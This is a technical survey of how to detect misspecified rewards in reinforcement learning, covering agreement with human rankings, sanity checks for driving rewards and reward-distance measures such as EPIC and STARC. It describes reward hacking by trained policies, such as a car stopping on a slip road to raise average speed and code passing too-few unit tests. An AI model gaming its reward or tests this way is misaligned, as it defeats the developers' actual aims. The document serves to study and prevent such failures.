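# Detecting reward misspecification empirically before and during training

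## What a misspecified reward is and what a test of it can show

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method on game-playing programs, simulated robots and traffic controllers, and it is now a standard part of training the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its weak point is the scoring rule, because people can seldom write down everything they want. They reward something close to it instead, such as clicks in place of a reader's satisfaction. A misspecified reward ranks some outcomes differently from the people whose aims it stands for, and training on it can push the system towards results they did not want. Researchers have devised a range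 of tests for this fault, some of which work before training begins and others only while it runs.

### Policies, rollouts and three kinds of reward

A policy is the trained system seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One complete run of a policy is a rollout, or trajectory. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 for each step at which the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards over a rollout is its return, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

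$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. For a language model things are usually simpler. The situation is a prompt $x$, the whole response $y$ counts as a single action, and one reward arrives at the end, with no discounting.

The thermostat has a hand-written reward function. These are common in simulated control and robotics, where a programmer can read off a speed or a temperature and put it into a formula. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from comparisons. People, or another AI model, look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model $r_\theta$, typically a language model with an extra output that yields a single number, then learns from many such pairs by minimising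 the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ of the score difference is the model's estimate of the probability that a judge would choose $y_c$. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response leads by 2, the loss is 2.13. Lambert points out that only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The constant could also vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another.

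Automatic checkers don't use a learned scorer. They compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run a program against unit tests, which feed it an input and compare the output with the expected one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats such a checker as software that can have bugs, which training can then exploit. A bug can be as simple as having too few tests. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and any program that passes those three earns the full reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stresses that such errors are persistent. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over training, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

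### What training does with the reward

Developers of language models start from a capable model and do not want to wreck it, so the usual objective has a second term that penalises drift:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the initial policy, meaning the policy as it stands before reinforcement learning begins. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

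$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial policy gives an odd response to some prompt 1% of the time and an ordinary one 99% of the time, and that after training each comes up half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)$, or about 1.61. With the two policies swapped it is 0.64, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The training objective uses the first order, which heavily penalizes responses that the initial policy almost never gave.

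A high enough reward can still outweigh the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the example, the odd response goes from 1% to 50% once its reward exceeds the ordinary response's by $4.6\beta$, which is less than half a point when $\beta$ is 0.1. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models (language models that write out long working before they answer) have dropped the KL term because their rewards seemed less prone to this problem and they wanted the model to explore more widely. Without that term, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.

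### Misspecification as a difference in ranking

Here, the true reward means the ranking of outcomes that people intend, and the proxy reward means the reward used in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define misspecification as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true reward's order of preference. They also define a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy, but the ranking is the more robust notion because adding 5 to every score of a reward model changes the gap everywhere without affecting training.

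The ranking has to cover gambles as well as single outcomes, because training compares policies by their average reward. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 10, 9 and 0, and the proxy gives them 10, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that always delivers the middle outcome has a true average of 9 but a proxy average of 1. A policy that delivers the best or the worst outcome on a coin toss averages 5 on both measures, so the proxy wrongly ranks it higher.

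*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a more natural reversal in a traffic simulation. A policy controlled cars that had to join a motorway from a slip road, among simulated human drivers. The aim was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Small policies merged, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. The invented numbers below show how average speed and journey time can rank the two behaviours differently over a 3 km stretch with 21 cars.

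| | The car merges | The car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 21 cars at 26 m/s | 20 cars at 30 m/s, one at 0 |
| Mean speed | 26 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Journey times | 115 s for everyone | 100 s for 20 cars, 900 s for one |
| Mean journey time | 115 s | 138 s |

The stopped car gives a better mean speed than the merge but a worse mean journey time. A stationary car adds a single zero to the average speed however long it waits, while its journey time keeps growing. If its whole journey took less than about 423 seconds, stopping it would be better on both measures, and someone who compared the two rewards only on short waits would find nothing wrong.

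Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards by the source of the error. The motorway reward is what they call an ontological misspecification, because it measures the right concept (absence of congestion) by the wrong quantity (speed). A reward can also include the right terms but weight them wrongly. For example, a traffic controller may be meant to keep both journey times and carbon emissions down, but its reward gives emissions too little weight. A reward can also have the wrong scope. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, its traffic jams may end up on local streets.

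These categories also apply fairly well to language models, though the traffic paper does not apply them there. Grading code with three unit tests per task is a problem of scope, because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. Checking only the final answer is a poor measure of sound reasoning. A reward model has the wrong weights if its judges cared too much for supportive answers and too little for accurate ones. In practice the categories overlap, and they are mainly useful for suggesting where to look for misspecification.

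Whether a reward is misspecified depends on whose aims it is meant to serve. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy reward and a patient's expected costs as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might choose the cheapest treatment plan over the safest. A wealthier patient could reasonably care only about health risk, and for that patient the same proxy would not be misspecified.

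### Faults in the reward and faults in the policy

Misspecification is a property of the reward, whether or not anyone trains on it. Reward hacking is behaviour in which a policy earns a high proxy reward without achieving what people intended. A misspecified reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Only five of the nine misspecified rewards that Pan and colleagues built led to a drop in true reward.

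In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that when policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards that order policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, giving everything the same score. Practically every misspecified reward is therefore hackable by some policy, so it is more useful to test whether training is likely to reach such a policy than whether one exists.

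*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy ends with a lower true reward than the base policy had. Overoptimisation is a stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. If true quality starts at the base policy's 50, climbs to 70 and then falls to 60 while the proxy reward keeps rising, the run has been in overoptimisation since the peak, but no hacking has occurred by the base-policy definition because 60 is still better than 50. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimised model has improved at earning the proxy reward, even on new examples, and the problem is the proxy itself.

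A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that always took the correct route. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong route. The agent followed this bot too and accumulated negative rewards, which were correct and which it could observe.

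Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour might have blamed the reward. Scoring the bad rollout with the training reward helps to identify the fault. A low score, as with the spheres, suggests the fault is in the policy, and a high score suggests it is in the reward. The check is not decisive. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a misspecified reward can produce much the same pattern of good results in training and bad ones in new conditions, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can be present at once.

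### What a test has to go on

Finding a wrong ranking requires a second ranking to compare it with. The reward's own scores cannot serve as that second ranking, because they are what is in doubt. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that where nobody has measured how far a proxy lies from the true objective, a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or hacking. They exempt mathematics and code because they consider the checkers there exact. This seems too generous for code. Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks in which more than a quarter of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

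The second ranking may come from human experts, a stricter checker or a larger model, and it can also be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes the verifier that supplies the training reward, a "golden" verifier that researchers use to evaluate the results, and an oracle that would always be right but that nobody has. Agreement between the training verifier and the golden one does not show that either is correct, and disagreement does not prove that the reward is wrong. Zhang examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward from MBPP's original tests but failed a much larger set of extra tests, and confirmed that the code was wrong in about 48% of them.

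Good judgements are also scarce. Experts cost money, and in applications such as traffic control or epidemic policy the true reward may be visible "only sporadically or not at all", in the words of Pan and colleagues. A test with few judgements can miss rare failures. If a form of bad behaviour occurs in 1% of the initial policy's rollouts, there is about a one in twenty chance that experts who check 300 of them will see no examples of it.

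Errors on 1% of outcomes might be tolerable if the policy stayed fixed, but training changes which outcomes are common. In the KL example above, a response went from 1% to 50% because its reward was modestly higher. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation against a learned reward similarly moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where its scores are least reliable. A reward can therefore match people's judgements on nearly everything the initial policy does and fail on most of what the trained policy does. Most of the differences between tests are in how they account for this shift.

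When the independent judgement is yes or no, the usual summary of a test's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a scorer ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three hacked rollouts suspicion scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two sound rollouts scores of 6 and 3. Of the six pairs of one hacked and one sound rollout, only the pair 4 and 6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common the positives are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. If one rollout in a thousand is a hack, a detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of sound rollouts can have an AUROC of 0.9, but about 99% of its alarms will be false.

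Before training, a tester can use the reward itself to score any constructed outcome, sample rollouts from the initial policy, and collect as many judgements as the budget allows. Training adds rollouts from the changing policy, a record of the reward and KL divergence over time, and the chance to collect judgements of behaviour that did not exist earlier. How much this later evidence adds varies. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained code model and marked the tasks on which wrong programs passed the original tests. During training, the reward for wrong programs fell largely on those same tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and the share of such rewards did not grow over 400 steps. The early audit predicted well where wrong programs would be rewarded, but it did not show how much this would harm the trained model. The harm was slight, since a model trained on the extra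 tests instead finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks. These were small models and short runs, and Zhang points to other work in which exploitation of the reward intensified as training went on.

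## Comparing a reward with human rankings and with a reference reward

A misspecified reward ranks some outcomes wrongly, so the most direct test is to compare its ranking with a human one. People who know the task rank a set of rollouts, a tester computes each rollout's return under the proposed reward, and a statistic summarises how closely the two rankings agree. The test does not require training a policy or writing a formula for the true reward.

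### Agreement with human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their version of this statistic the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings that may contain ties. For every pair of rollouts that the person has compared, the tester checks whether the reward puts the pair in the same order, and then computes

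$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only by the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Five rollouts make ten pairs. Suppose the person and the reward agree on the order of 7 pairs and disagree on 2, and the reward gives equal returns to both rollouts in the last pair although the person prefers one. The coefficient is $(7-2)/\sqrt{10 \times 9}$, or about 0.53. It would be 0.6 if the reward had ordered the tied pair correctly and 0.4 if it had ordered it wrongly.

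People can also rank gambles over rollouts. In a toy driving example from the paper, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Anyone would agree with that order, so the coefficient on these three rollouts is 1. Muslimani and colleagues then add a policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. Five of the six pairs now agree, and the coefficient drops to 0.67. The coefficient counts wrong pairs without weighing how bad they are, so this score may look tolerable even though the reward ranks driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. The list of disagreements is therefore worth reading as well as the score.

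The discount factor can also change the ranking, so the coefficient applies to a reward and a discount factor together. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each step of progress, drives for 50 steps and then loses 60 points for crashing. Without discounting, the drive has a return of −10, which is lower than the 0 for staying parked. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 3.2, because the crash comes late and subtracts only about 36 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is 13.8. Discounting therefore ranks the drive above staying parked in both cases, so a tester should compute returns with the discount factor that the training run will use.

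The choice of rollouts also matters, because the coefficient gives no information about kinds of behaviour that they leave out. Muslimani and colleagues advise ranking behaviours that differ in kind, and took theirs from partly trained agents. They scored 54 rewards on sets of 12 rollouts and again on 1,200. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83, which rose to 0.93 when the small sets had 25 rollouts. This is encouraging, because few experts would rank 1,200 rollouts. However, the environment was a grid of 16 cells, and the large set came from the same kind of agent as the small ones.

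### Studies with reward designers

The 2025 paper also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners compared rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food and water in its corners. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. In each round, a participant saw two candidate rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 rollouts, then picked the reward that seemed to fit the ranking better.

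Participants who saw only the reward formulas picked the one that trains better policies 65% of the time. Showing them the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised it to 95%. Their rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot added. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure and so contained no human error, and the study did not count the time needed to produce a ranking. The choices were also fairly clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained with one reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger in a 200-step episode, against roughly 30 to 52 for the other.

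*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder study. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should touch down between two flags. This time a human expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, so they could work out where the reward agreed with the expert. The other six also saw the coefficient.

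Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other (p = 0.042). Workload was also about 30% lower in the group with the coefficient. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The second group's mean and standard error are both 0.20, as they would be if one of its five rewards worked every time and the other four never did. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 weight adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

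The same paper therefore tried to learn the reward by maximising the coefficient directly. Counting pairs gives no gradient to follow, so Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

$$\tilde{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big].$$

Here $G$ is a rollout's return, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first rollout and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in returns. As $\alpha$ grows, the expression approaches the coefficient.

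Soft-TAC differs from the Bradley-Terry loss mainly in how it treats large errors. With $\alpha = 1$ and a pair that the model orders wrongly by 5 points, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference is about 0.99, close to its maximum, whereas that of Soft-TAC is about 0.0002. Training with Soft-TAC therefore barely corrects pairs that the model gets badly wrong. This is useful if the person mislabelled them, but if the labels were right, the model's worst mistakes remain.

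The results were mixed. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% with the usual loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Agents trained on the environment's standard reward landed there 100% of the time. Two further tests, on a simulated reaching arm and a simulated hopping leg, used human ratings from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Kharyal and colleagues prefer ratings to comparisons partly because a rating can show that two rollouts are both poor. The arm's average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC, −30.6 with the usual loss and −3.5 with the true reward. The leg's was 1,011 with Soft-TAC, 991 with the usual loss and 2,540 with the true reward.

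The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences favoured shorter lap times. Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, compared with 0.5 under the usual loss, and the average lap took 271 seconds instead of 278. Rewards learned from preferences for aggressive driving made cars leave the track more often but did not significantly improve their finishing position. A model that maximises agreement will score well on its own training pairs, so it can only be tested on pairs it was not trained on.

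### Sanity checks for hand-written rewards

Sometimes comparing one well-chosen pair of outcomes is enough to show that a reward conflicts with human rankings. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

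The two rewards that passed could still be far too tolerant of risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability $p$ of a safe trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe trip}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With the toy returns above (10, 0 and −50), $p$ is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and each crash happens halfway, there is one collision every 55 km. Raising that distance to 100,000 km would require a crash penalty of about 100,000 points, with a safe trip still earning 10.

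Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have scored driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Real-world standards apply to all of the rewards except one, which came from a racing video game.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an unskilled policy never to move. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, while the true reward stays fixed. Their calculations leave out discounting, as is conventional for tasks with a definite end, but nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. The 50-step drive showed that a reward can pass the crash check without discounting and fail it with the discount factor used in training.

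Another check is whether the reward encourages a way of acting instead of measuring a result, which is called reward shaping. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding a car for keeping to the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Shaping can speed up learning, but it also changes how the reward ranks behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true objective.

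If a trained policy already behaves oddly, the tester can take one of its rollouts, edit out the odd behaviour with as few changes as possible, and compute the return of each version. A higher return for the original suggests a loophole in the reward. Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of these four checks as a fault in the reward.

Their other four checks only raise warnings. A reward may omit an outcome that matters, such as passengers' comfort, or count the same damage twice. A paper may leave out details such as the discount factor. Designers may have tuned the reward until one algorithm behaved well, which can overfit the reward to that algorithm and to the length of the trial runs. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards this way.

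The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts describe that period. The crash check needs only arithmetic and a judgement that almost nobody disputes, so skipping it is hard to justify. But such checks find only the faults that someone thinks to look for.

### Why raw differences between rewards mislead

A tester sometimes has a complete reference reward to compare with. On benchmarks, researchers wrote the true reward themselves. In other cases, a trusted scorer exists but is too slow or expensive for training, as with the gold reward models used for language models. The obvious approach is to train a policy on the new reward and then score that policy with the reference.

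Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a reward by the policy trained on it can mislead in both directions. A good reward may look bad because the training algorithm failed, and a bad one may look good because its errors have not yet affected the policy's behavior. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst outcome.

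Comparing the two rewards number by number is no better, because very different numbers can express the same preferences. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves all rankings alone. Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each situation, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

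The added terms cancel along a rollout, except for the potential of the first situation and a discounted term for the last. If the rollout never ends, the discounted term approaches zero.

For example, a corridor might have a start, a middle and a goal, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. The direct route has a return of 9, and a route that wastes one step at the start has a return of 8.1. Adding potential-based shaping, with a potential of 2 at the start, 6 in the middle and 0 at the goal, changes the rewards along the direct route from 0 and 10 to 3.4 and 4. The returns of the two routes become 7 and 6.1. Both fall by 2, the potential of the start, so the direct route is still better by 0.9.

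The cancellation depends on the rollouts having a common starting point. A rollout that begins in the middle of the corridor has a return of 10 under the original reward and 4 under the shaped one. Before shaping, it therefore ranks above the direct route from the start, and after shaping it ranks below that route, although the best action in each place has not changed. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential shaping can change their coefficient unless the rollouts in each compared pair share the same distribution of starting situations.

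When a language model's whole response counts as a single action, shaping adds the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves that constant undetermined.

### EPIC: canonicalise, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards that ignores scaling and potential shaping. They call it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step, canonicalisation, puts each reward into a standard form:

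$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The tester draws the situations $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ independently from chosen distributions. The expectation uses the average reward for leaving $s$, the average for leaving $s'$ and the overall average. A high potential at $s$ lowers both the reward for the move from $s$ to $s'$ and the average reward for leaving $s$, so subtracting that average removes the effect. The term for $s'$ does the same for the potential at $s'$.

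In an invented example with two situations, X and Y, reward A is 1 for moving from X to Y and 0 otherwise. Reward B adds shaping to reward A, with potentials of 4 at X and 0 at Y and a discount factor of 0.5.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B | Either reward after canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | −2 | −0.375 |
| X to Y | 1 | −3 | 0.375 |
| Y to X | 0 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Y to Y | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

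Under reward B the average move out of X earns −2.5, the average move out of Y earns 1, and the overall average is −0.75. The canonical reward for moving from X to Y is therefore $-3 + 0.5 \times 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$, the same as for reward A. The raw rewards have a correlation of −0.68, which on its own would make them look nearly opposite.

In the second step the tester takes a sample of transitions, meaning single moves from one situation to the next, and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

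$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

The distance is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, as in the table, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Positive scaling and constant shifts don't change the Pearson correlation, so they don't change the distance either.

A small distance also limits regret, the return that people lose, by their own reward, when a policy follows the other one. For a reference reward $R_A$, a tested reward $R_B$ and their best policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, Gleave and colleagues proved that

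$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R_A,R_B).$$

$G_A$ is the expected return under the reference reward, and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures that reward's overall size. $K$ measures how much the sample under-represents what the two best policies do. If one of them makes a move half the time at some step, and that move makes up only one in a thousand of the sample's moves, $K$ is at least 500.

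The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is loose in practice. With a $K$ of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.1 guarantees only that regret stays below 160, even though no policy could lose more than 20 if all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

EPIC needs a reference reward, which most real tasks lack. Gleave and colleagues suggest that testers could still compare several learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the rewards share training data or judges, because they may then share mistakes.

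### What DARD, STARC and SRRD change

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it compares rewards on transitions that could never happen in training. This is a strength in principle, since those transitions may become possible elsewhere, but a learned reward has no basis for scoring them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward's score for that transition is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC would include it in its average.

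The alternative from Wulfe and colleagues, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. It averages over situations that can follow $s$ or $s'$ and keeps EPIC's correlation step. One of the three averages still includes some impossible moves, though they found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to these. For learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did in simulations of navigation among moving agents and of a robot arm. They gave no bound on regret.

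Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise both distances in *STARC*. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the reward's values, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little. A loss that is small relative to those values may therefore be most of the difference between the best and worst policies. Against DARD, they construct an environment with three states in a fixed cycle and two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. DARD gives these rewards a positive distance even though they rank all policies identically.

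STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. Its canonicalisation removes potential shaping and also a second harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as 5 for both, so no policy gains or loses by the change. STARC treats the two versions as equal and EPIC does not. One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, estimate the future return $V^\pi(s)$ that it earns from each situation, and compute

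$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a situation that can really follow from taking action $a$ in $s$. The tester then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the two results are.

This gives bounds in both directions. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected return under the two rewards. If the second reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

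$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that does not depend on the two rewards. The bound covers every pair of policies, whereas the original EPIC bound covers only the best ones, and it measures the loss against the most that anyone could lose. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form. For any two rewards at a positive distance, there is some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a fixed multiple of that distance. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.2, say, does not by itself tell a tester how much performance is at stake.

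Another practical problem is missing data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will produce fewer than 400 of them. The standard EPIC estimator adds up the sampled rewards but divides by the number that full coverage would supply, so every missing transition counts as a reward of zero and the shaping no longer cancels.

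They demonstrated this on an example with eight situations and random potentials of up to 20. Canonicalisation should map every shaped version of the reward to the same value. It did so with full coverage, where the standard deviation across 1,000 simulations was 0. The standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four averages so that more of the leftover shaping cancels. Let $M$ be the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward. The leftover shaping, relative to the largest value a canonical reward could take, is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. These bounds hold if nearly all the missing transitions are ones the environment's dynamics would not naturally produce. SRRD also has an upper bound on regret.

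In two 20 by 20 simulated worlds, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it. The distance between the two should be zero. SRRD approached zero at lower coverage than DARD, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When agents could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did barely better than a correlation with no canonicalisation. They left out STARC to avoid the iterative computation needed to estimate $V^\pi$.

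They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward had come from, in seven environments with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In the combat game StarCraft II, for example, it was right 76.5% of the time on hand-specified rewards, against 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. These tests show that SRRD is better at removing shaping from patchy data, but not whether it better predicts what training on a reward will produce.

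### How well the distances predict training

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC's predictions in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards by different methods, measured the distance of each from the reference reward, and trained new policies on them. The table gives the distances for transitions from a random policy and for transitions from a mixture of a random policy and an expert. It also gives the average return of the trained policies under the reference reward.

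| Reward used in training | Distance, random policy | Distance, mixture | Return | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, scoring situations only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, scoring situations and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

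Small distances corresponded to good policies and large distances to bad ones, even after the researchers moved the wall. The four rewards fall into two groups so far apart that almost any sensible measure might have separated them, but distance and regret also rose and fell together during reward learning.

The two rewards learned from demonstrations show how a bad reward can go unnoticed. Each was learned alongside a policy, and in the original maze those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as policies trained on the reference reward. Only new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the moves the first policies made but wrong for the moves a new policy makes early in training.

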